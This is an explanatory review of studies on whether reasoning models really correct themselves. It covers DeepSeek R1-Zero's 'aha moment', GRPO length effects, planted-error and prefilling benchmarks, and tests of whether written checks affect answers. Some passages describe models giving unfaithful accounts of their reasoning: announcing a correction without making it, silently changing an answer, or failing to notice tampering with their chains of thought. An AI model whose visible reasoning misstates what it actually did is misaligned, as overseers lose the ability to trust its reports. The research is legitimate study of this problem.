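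These counts cover the whole run, which is a big improvement on one excerpt. However, words like "but" and "however" are common in text that corrects nothing, and the answers also became much longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the base model and the finished R1-Zero the same 500 MATH questions. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If DeepSeek counted words per answer and its answers lengthened by a similar factor, the listed words did not become a larger share of the text.

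Longer answers alone can't explain the spike in "wait", because the model had almost never used the word before. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a training answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that answer length and performance jumped as a result. Under the old limit, an answer cut off while the model was still reconsidering would usually have received no reward. The model already used "wait" occasionally before the change, so the new limit didn't introduce the word, but it may have caused part of the spike.

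Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO, the training algorithm, may also make answers longer. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores each one against the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, dividing each answer's effect by its length. If two wrong answers both score −1, a 1,000-token answer contributes −0.001 per token and a 10,000-token answer only −0.0001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a second scaling factor, wrong answers did not keep getting longer.

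### Was the behaviour there before training?

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several teams reported aha moments in smaller models they had trained in a similar way. In an earlier post, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, the same group (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked whether reinforcement learning had produced these moments. They gave six base models 500 MATH questions and sampled eight answers to each question at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. All the models except Llama-3.1-8B used phrases such as "recheck" or "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning.

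They also reused a question that SimpleRL-Zero, one of the replications, had used to illustrate its trained model's aha moment. The project's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already corrected itself on that question. That one transcript is enough to show that the behaviour didn't require the training.

But Qwen's base models are an imperfect test of what a model does before reinforcement learning. Alibaba included question-and-answer data from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math, and all the Qwen2.5 base models the group tested answered questions most readily when the questions came without added instructions. Liu and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-V3-Base itself for their March paper. It also produced reflective passages, some with the words "aha" and "wait".

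The printed examples vary in quality. In one, the base model writes "Aha!" when it proposes a trigonometric identity to try, which is an idea and not a correction. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. DeepSeek's excerpt contains no useful result after its remark.

Liu and colleagues counted such a passage only if it contained one of 15 listed phrases and GPT-4o-mini also flagged it, because each method made mistakes alone. The phrase search wrongly flagged "increase k and check again", an ordinary instruction in a trial-and-error procedure. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged an answer that tried 496 and then 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4. The researchers left "wait" and "try again" off the list because they caused too many false matches.

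The counts make reflection look more common than it was, because they include every question with a reflection in at least one of its eight answers. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of containing a reflection, about 34% of questions would be counted.

### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. It examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the model used the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace it.

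Training text was a much more reliable source of the word "wait". Of 14 models whose base models did not use the word, 13 began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning transcripts. OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every training stage, used "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, which included reasoning transcripts.

DeepSeek's appendix fits this explanation. The company says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek concludes that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning text.

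R1-Zero may resemble the one exception among the 18 runs. The exception's base model used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to start a correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a very rare word much more common, but that increase doesn't show that training created the behaviour.

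### Did the reflections help?

In their February post, Liu and colleagues used the term "superficial self-reflection" for passages that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one or repeated the same reasoning without reaching any answer. In one example of the first kind, Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed the correct x = 12 to x = 4.

In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most of that model's answers were wrong. It scored 33.0% on MATH-500 with the same prompt format in the group's later tests, so about two thirds of its reflective phrases would appear in wrong answers even if reflection had no connection with accuracy.

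An appendix to the March paper has a better comparison. Liu and colleagues took questions for which at least one of eight R1-Zero answers contained reflection, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

Comparing answers to the same question is important because a model may reflect more on hard questions. The comparison gives no sign of a large benefit from reflection, but it doesn't show harm either. If reflection made no difference, chance alone would make answers with reflection more accurate on about half the questions and less accurate on the rest. "No more accurate" also includes ties, which should be common for a model that scores 95.9% on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might help during training by leading the model to try more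 approaches, even if it adds little afterwards.

### A million transcripts

The largest count is by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained small models with GRPO and saved copies during training. In the main experiment, they tested 20 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. Each copy answered every question eight times at each of four temperatures, which produced 723,200 transcripts. Another 320,000 came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on the mathematics problems.

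The researchers looked for changes of strategy. They first selected transcripts that contained a cue such as "wait" or "I was wrong". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting an earlier idea, switching methods or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases counted as no change. Human readers found no changes of strategy in 100 answers without a cue word, which suggests that the cue-word filter missed few.

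The judge, GPT-4o, was checked against human annotators on only 20 transcripts. It agreed with the majority of annotators at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of humans reached only 0.42, so people found the category hard to apply. The human instructions also excluded minor arithmetic and algebra fixes, so an annotator might well have rejected the puppy transcript, in which the model replaced one number and kept the same method.

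In one of the 20 transcripts, the model changed strategy without correcting anything. The question was how many values a can take if a < b, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. The model left 7 out of the prime factors of 210 and concluded that a and b were both 210. It noticed that this contradicted a < b, tried other combinations and decided that there were infinitely many values, but the correct answer is 8. GPT-4o still labelled the transcript as containing a change.

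Across all models and tasks, 6.31% of transcripts contained a change. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, transcripts with a change were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter test for a true "aha moment". It applies to a problem and a saved copy of the model, and has three conditions:

1. Every earlier copy nearly always failed the problem.
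2. Every earlier copy rarely changed strategy on it.
3. In the current copy, answers with a change are right more often than its answers overall, by more than a set margin.

The detector flagged 1.79% of samples. This tests for sudden insight during training, as in DeepSeek's story, not for self-correction in general. A model that reliably corrected itself from the start would fail the second condition.

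### Most of the changes came from one puzzle

The 2.57% figure is very weak evidence about whether changing strategy helps, because Qwen2.5-1.5B changed strategy far more often on Rush Hour boards than on the other tasks, and it solved almost none of those boards whether or not it changed strategy.

| Task | Transcripts | Contain a change | Right, with a change | Right, without one | Gap on the same problem |
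|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points, not significant |
| MATH-500 | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.03 points |

By these figures, Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the transcripts with a change. Without Rush Hour, accuracy is 15.0% for transcripts with a change and 27.9% for the others. Transcripts with a change are then about half as accurate as the others, compared with less than a sixth when Rush Hour is included. On crosswords, transcripts with a change were more accurate than the others.

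The last column comes from regressions with problem fixed effects, which remove differences in difficulty by comparing transcripts on the same problem. On MATH-500, this cuts the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of the raw gap seems to reflect which problems led the model to change strategy.

### Changes follow trouble

Even the remaining 8.3 points don't show that changing strategy does harm. Suppose a model attempts one problem 1,000 times. In 500 attempts its first approach works, and it never switches to another. In the other 500 its first approach fails. In 50 of those failed attempts it detects the failure and switches to another approach, which gives the right answer in 10.

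In this example, attempts at the same problem are right 20% of the time when they contain a change and 52.6% of the time when they don't. Yet every change happened in an attempt that would otherwise have failed, and the changes raised the number of right answers from 500 to 510. A regression with problem fixed effects would still show a large negative association, because it doesn't account for whether an attempt was already going wrong.

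The study's results on uncertainty fit this explanation. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. In the 80% of mathematics transcripts where the model was less uncertain, those with a change of strategy were 22.9 points less accurate than those without one. In the most uncertain 20%, the gap was 7.4 points and was not statistically significant in the regression. A change of strategy is a stronger sign that something has gone wrong when the model is confident and usually right than when it is already struggling.

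d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the changes are symptoms of unstable generation and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their data support the first half of that conclusion. The second half requires knowing how the same attempts would have ended without the change.

### How far do the results apply to DeepSeek's models?

The small models had little chance to develop the behaviour that DeepSeek described. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro started from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, trained them for at most 1,000 steps, and capped mathematics answers at 750 tokens. R1-Zero was trained for ten times as many steps and could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31% to 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 4.8 and 8.2 points for the two larger models in the study.

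The prompts also asked the model to reconsider its work. The mathematics prompt told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and the crossword prompt told it to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. Some of the changes were therefore responses to an instruction and not strictly spontaneous.

As a check on larger models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and GPT-4o on the same tasks. Their figures imply that R1 got about 53% on MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek reports 97.3%. GPT-4o got about 65%, compared with 74.6% in DeepSeek's tests. A likely reason for R1's much larger shortfall is the prompt's 750-token limit, since R1 normally reasons at length and DeepSeek allowed it 32,768 tokens. Strict answer matching may also have lowered both models' scores. Whatever the cause, R1 scored more than 40 points below DeepSeek's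 reported result, so this test is a poor guide to how R1 normally behaves.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often R1 changed strategy on these problems. Its main text puts the rate at 0.00% to 0.25%, depending on temperature, and calls the number of cases extremely small. A table in the appendix gives 4.70% to 5.17%, or about 200 cases at each temperature. According to the table, R1 was right 17% to 25% of the time when it changed strategy and 53% to 56% of the time when it didn't.

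The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B also conflict. For the mathematics runs at temperature 0.7, the share of transcripts in which GPT-4o found a change is 2.2% in one table and 0.3% in another. For the same 83,200 crossword transcripts, those with a change did 10.5 points better in one table and 6.2 points worse in another. Changes of strategy are uncommon on MATH-500 by any of these figures, but the exact rates, and even the direction of the crossword result, are unreliable.

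Mathematics problems may also be poorly suited to finding aha moments. *AhaPro* found an average of 0.03 per problem on MATH-500, 0.32 on AIME 2024 and 0.53 on its own picture puzzles. It also compared models' first and final answers, which largely avoids the problem that models tend to change course when they are already struggling. All eleven recent models it tested were more accurate in their final answers than in their first, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, but its visible reasoning averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, so its first visible answer may not have been the first it generated.

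These models also often noticed a problem without making an effective revision afterwards. Depending on the model, this happened in 32.7% to 66.9% of the transcripts with an explicitly noticed conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus noticed a conflict in 77.8% of its transcripts but revised effectively in fewer than half of those.

### Asking for a second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested prompted self-correction. They ran each question a second time with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.21% to 40.62%, a gain of 8.41 points. Their counts of improved and worsened answers give the repair and damage rates.

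| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 50,574 | 23,500 | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 5,380 | 5,004 | 7.2% | 62.0% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 2,156 | 1,309 | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 27,106 | 36,439 | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 points |

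In its second pass on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Its score rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The improvement was still more than resampling would explain, since a fresh attempt would be expected to lose as many right answers as it gained, and the second pass gained more than twice as many as it lost.

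The paper describes such prompting as reliably helpful, but Llama did worse with it. The gains are also weak evidence about DeepSeek's claim, because the researchers decided when the model should reconsider.

### What reinforcement learning may add

DeepSeek's strongest defence is its argument, in the appendix, that wide exposure to reasoning text lets the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can "identify and optimize" the good ones. On this account, a base model already reflects occasionally, mostly badly, and training makes useful reflection more common, so R1-Zero need not have invented anything. This claim is more modest than the paper's talk of "self-evolution" and fits the later evidence better.

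Liu and colleagues describe much the same process in their February post. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned nothing. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to finish its responses and format them properly, so they got shorter. It then began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations, and its responses got longer again. It also wrote more superficial reflections, but they interpret the training overall as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection.

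Experiments on OLMo-3 provide more direct evidence. Reinforcement learning from its base model raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.3% to 84.9% and the use of "wait" from 5.07 to 12.68 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues also inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and compared how the model continued these and correct solutions. After the training, words such as "wait" distinguished the two kinds of continuation more sharply, although the model also used them more readily overall. Training the same base model with a different version of GRPO did not produce a comparable increase in "wait", so the effect depends on the training recipe.

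## Can models recover from errors planted in their reasoning?

A model's own errors are hard to study in an experiment. Strong models make few errors on standard tests. For example, a model that scores 96% on GSM8K gets only about 53 of the 1,319 problems wrong. Models also fail on different problems, so a model that repairs half of its errors may have made errors that were easier to repair. And when a model doesn't correct an error, it may have lacked the knowledge to do so.

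To test whether a model can recover from an error, researchers write a mistake into a solution, let the model continue from there and check whether it still reaches the right answer. They can then give every model the same mistake, and they know exactly where it is.

### The same mistake in two places

A language model receives a chat as one long text, with special markers showing which passages belong to the user and which to the model. Normally the model writes all of its own passages, but a researcher can write the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. This technique is called prefilling.

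Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* illustrates its method with the question of what 1 + 1 is. When Tsui put "The answer is 3." at the start of the model's answer, the model ended its turn without adding anything. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model replied that 3 was wrong and the answer was 2. The model could clearly do the sum, so it didn't leave the 3 in its own answer for lack of knowledge.

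Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy here is the share of questions the model ends up answering correctly. On altered GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 1.9% when the error was in its own answer and 65.2% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652 = 97.1%.

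The benchmark has three sets of questions. The easiest has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. The second has 1,313 GSM8K problems, each with a solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models really made. Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%.

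| Average accuracy of the 14 models | Error in the model's answer | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Altered GSM8K solutions | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder problems, real mistakes | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own answers and Mistral Small 24B from 4.2%. Tsui also tested two closed models that allowed prefilling. Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger of the two, had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

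The two conditions differ in more than whose error it seems to be. The model has to reply to a user's message, while an answer that already says "The answer is 3." looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop writing after an answer has been given.

### What "Wait" and more training changed

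Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the altered GSM8K solutions, "Wait" raised average accuracy to 80%, "But" to about 61%, and "However" to about 60%.

This is good evidence that the models could often fix the errors, but not that they would do so spontaneously, because the researcher prompted them to reconsider with "Wait", much as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did with a second pass. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to introduce errors into correct work.

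Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, 95% of examples have at most one correction marker. In two collections of transcripts from reasoning models, the typical example has 30 markers in one and 170 in the other. Some of this difference arises because the transcripts are longer, as with DeepSeek's word counts.

A more direct test was to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning transcripts that included corrections. Over 98% of them were not about mathematics, yet the blind spot on the three sets shrank by 76.0%. On altered GSM8K solutions, the model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own answer, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The fall also makes the blind spot smaller, although it reflects no improvement in self-correction. If accuracy on errors in the user's message had stayed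 the same, the blind spot would still have fallen sharply, but to 44% instead of 35%.

Tsui also compared the model's internal activity in the two conditions and found a consistent difference. When Llama-3.1-8B was processing an error in its own answer, shifting its activity towards the pattern for a user's message raised its accuracy on the altered GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly changed this part of the model's activity, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

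### The models' own errors were much harder to catch

Tsui then repeated the comparison with errors that small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, moving them into a user's message to test whether the models could have caught them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 9.9% of 274 errors in one collection of mathematics solutions, compared with 65.2% for the planted GSM8K errors. Some difference is expected because the model had already missed these 274 errors, often on problems that were too hard for it. Tsui treats the figures as a lower limit on the share of missed errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that limit may be slightly too high, since a model replying to a user can solve the problem again from scratch and get it right by chance.

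### Recovery in ordinary models

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model finished the solution. In another version of the experiment, all seven models continued altered openings from a different model.

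| GSM8K accuracy | No planted error | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Only QwQ and R1 were marketed as reasoning models, but all seven models recovered from planted errors at least some of the time. In one transcript, the question sets overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered opening of the reasoning uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the overtime rate as $15, wrote that the multiplier in the question is 1.2, and changed the rate to $12.

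The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on altered GSM8K solutions. Llama recovered in 27.5% of Tsui's cases and in 43.1% of those where Silver and colleagues altered the opening of its own solution. For Qwen, the figures were 58.0% and 41.8%. Tsui emphasises how much less often models recover from such errors than from a user's, while Silver and colleagues emphasise that ordinary models recover at all. They call this behaviour "robust", which is hard to reconcile with Command R7B's loss of 77 of its 88 points.

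### Why other studies get such different results

*Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) reports some of the more pessimistic results, from tests of two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When another model altered one influential step in the first half of each solution, accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. The paper reports signs of reflection in fewer than 10% of responses, although the exact figures on MathVista, a set of 1,000 visual mathematics problems, were 9.4% for VL-Rethinker and 10.4% for LLaVA-CoT. Of the responses with such signs, 63.8% of VL-Rethinker's and 27.9% of LLaVA-CoT's ended in the right answer.

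In one of the more optimistic studies, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points in their own correct solutions. They inserted wrong steps, false facts and other disruptions, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations were right, which the researchers describe as almost perfect recovery.

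Differences in scoring explain some of the gap. Ding and Zhang looked for words such as "wait", "however" and "check", so they would miss a model that replaces a wrong number without using any of them. If about 250 of VL-Rethinker's 1,000 MathVista answers were right, at most 60 of those contained one of these words. The other studies scored the final answer, which can overcount corrections because a model can reach the right answer by guessing or by ignoring the planted step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) documents right answers after errors that the visible reasoning never corrects.

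Recovery also depends on **the type of error**. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial GSM8K solutions to complete. A false equation such as 9 × 4 = 15 lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 95% to 39%, but redundant remarks did not lower it. When the partial solution switched units, for example from minutes to seconds, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%. The model often answered in the new unit, although some questions didn't specify one.

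The newer and larger models in that study lost little. With the false equations, GPT-5.2's score fell by seven points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. However, the models seem to have read the partial solutions as someone else's work. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, described one error as a typo in "the partial solution". Tsui's results indicate that models correct errors more easily when they appear to be someone else's than when they appear to be their own.

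Recovery may depend more on the amount of wrong text planted than on its type. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*) inserted whole lines of reasoning that led to a wrong answer or addressed another question. Accuracy fell severely, even though they used some of the same models as von Recum and colleagues, small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts. When the inserted text was a complete wrong solution or a complete solution to a slightly different question, adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half its normal level at most.

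Yang and colleagues also read 30 failures in which a 70-billion-parameter model was given the start of an irrelevant solution and continued it. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check some detail of the irrelevant problem. A reader who saw only the sentences where it reconsidered might mistake them for careful self-correction.

The study by von Recum and colleagues also favoured recovery because it used only problems that all nine models had already solved. And some of its planted errors, which a language model wrote, may not have been errors. One problem asks for a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times N. The paper's example of a wrong step is that 500 + N is 12 less than nine times N. This step is correct and leads straight to the answer, 64, so a model that continues from it has no error to recover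 from.

Recovery varies widely between models in every comparison. R1 kept almost all of its accuracy in Silver and colleagues' test, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. Small ordinary models did worst. QwQ recovered 66.4% of the time from its own altered openings but only 24.0% of the time from another model's, which is a reason not to treat recovery as a fixed ability. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on the style of the preceding text.

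The token budget seems to matter little for non-reasoning models. Tsui allowed 1,024 tokens, then raised the limit to 4,096 on the hardest set. When the error was in the model's own answer, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 stayed at 9.2%. Reasoning models need more tokens. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and nearly five times as long in the ninth. A strict limit could prevent many of those recoveries.

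### Noticing an error and repairing it

When a planted error survives to the final answer, we can't tell whether the model failed to notice it or noticed it but couldn't fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separates these two possibilities by leaving the models' own errors in place and inserting expressions of doubt about them.

Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters wrote 15,200 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time, so that the model would be capable of correcting an error. Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't see the confidence ratings, then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. In a check against human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions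 and wrongly reported an error in 3 of 100 correct ones.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, at under 2% of those by Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and at none of Phi-4's. Theron also compared wrong steps with correct ones at the same position. The wrong step had the lower confidence only 50% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

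To test whether the model could recover from an error, Theron cut each solution off right after the wrong step, replaced the confidence figures with 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Theron also did this after correct steps and with other wordings, producing 27,568 continuations in total. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence fell below 50%.

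| Model | After a wrong step, 95% tag | After a wrong step, 10% tag | After a correct step, 95% tag | After a correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

All four models repaired more errors when given a low number, although it contained no hint about what was wrong. Without the instruction to re-examine, the gains were between 3.7 and 22.5 points. Even with the instruction, more than 60% of the wrong steps still led to a wrong answer on problems the models could sometimes solve, so failing to notice errors is only part of the difficulty.

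The low tag also hurt Llama when it followed a correct step, lowering its score by 22.8 points. Llama showed signs of backtracking in 91.7% of those continuations, almost the same as the 92.3% after wrong steps, so it was responding to the tag rather than to whether the step was correct.

These figures show how accurate a warning has to be before it helps. If a share q of warnings follow real errors,

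change in accuracy = q × gain after wrong steps − (1 − q) × loss after correct steps.

The change is positive when q, the share of warnings that are right, is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). For Llama, this threshold is 22.8 ÷ (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. It is 81% for Mistral and about 21% for Phi-4, although Phi-4's figures come from only 25 problems.

Theron measured noticing only by the numbers that the models wrote, which may not reflect what they detect. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity. Given one right and one wrong transcript, it ranked them correctly 95% of the time, while a classifier that used only the text did so 59% of the time. Yet the models rated their confidence in the wrong transcripts at 4.55 out of 5, close to the 4.87 for right ones.

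Attempts to use this internal signal to repair the errors failed. The classifier already reached 79% after the first reasoning step, so it may have been partly detecting the problem's difficulty rather than a particular mistake. Still, if a model's stated confidence doesn't change after an error, that doesn't prove the error had no effect on the model's internal state.

### What planted errors cannot show

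A planted error may differ noticeably from the errors a model makes on its own. Silver and colleagues warn that their alterations may be unusually easy to spot, and suggest planting wrong steps that the model would be likely to produce. A current model would not often make a mistake like 9 × 4 = 15.

Models are generally poor at recognising tampering, though. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the reasoning transcripts they gave to four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models did no better than chance at identifying the altered ones without a warning, and usually only slightly better with one.

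When Napa and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step and told the models they had done so, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of exam questions. But the models almost never located a missing or reworded step. Planted errors that clash with the surrounding steps therefore probably make recovery look easier than it is.

Most companies don't let outsiders prefill their best models' reasoning, so the evidence comes mainly from open models and older closed ones. Silver and colleagues couldn't be certain that every company hosting the open models handled the prefilled text as advertised.

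Recovery from planted errors does not measure how often a model corrects its own errors, because researchers usually plant errors in problems the model can solve, whereas its own errors tend to fall on problems it finds hard. Reasoning models recovered from nearly all the wrong steps that von Recum and colleagues inserted, but Kang and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, reflection after the first answer removed only about 2% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers.

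The recovery rate for planted errors can also underestimate how often a model recovers from its own. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 1.9% of the errors that Tsui planted in its GSM8K answers. In Theron's original solutions, before any tampering with the tags, the same model reached the right answer in 120 (17%) of the 701 that Claude had flagged as containing an error. Nobody could have predicted the 17% from the 1.9%, although the problems and prompts were different, and some of the 120 solutions were probably flagged wrongly or contained two mistakes that cancelled out.

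## Does a written correction change the answer?

Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Researchers gave this problem to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, and planted the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 in its reasoning. The model concluded that Janet makes $20. When the researchers inserted the word "Wait", it wrote that this didn't seem right, but went through the same numbers and got $20 again. After it finished reasoning, it used 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer and gave the correct total, $18, without mentioning the change.

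In this transcript from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the model announces a correction without changing its reasoning, then changes the reasoning later without comment. The transcript separates three things that are easy to confuse in a printed self-correction: the announcement, the visible change in the reasoning, and the computation inside the model that determines the final answer.

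As with the puppy transcript, the text can't show whether the model relied on its written check. The transcript could be identical even if the model would have given the same answer whatever the check contained. To find out, someone has to alter the check and see whether the answer changes.

### Altering one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested every sentence of a model's reasoning. They changed the numbers in a sentence by up to 3, or deleted the sentence if it had none. They then cut the reasoning off at that point, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer it gives after its full, unaltered reasoning.

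Altering only the check can make a useful one look useless, because the earlier steps may be enough to give the right answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, to see whether an intact check could rescue the answer. The True-Thinking Score combines the two comparisons:

score = ½ × (|a − b| + |c − d|)

When the earlier steps are intact, a is the probability of the answer with the step intact, and b is the probability with the step altered. The probabilities c and d are the corresponding values when the earlier steps are altered.

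The table applies the formula to two checks, with invented numbers.

| | a | b | c | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the model uses | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Check that the model ignores | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

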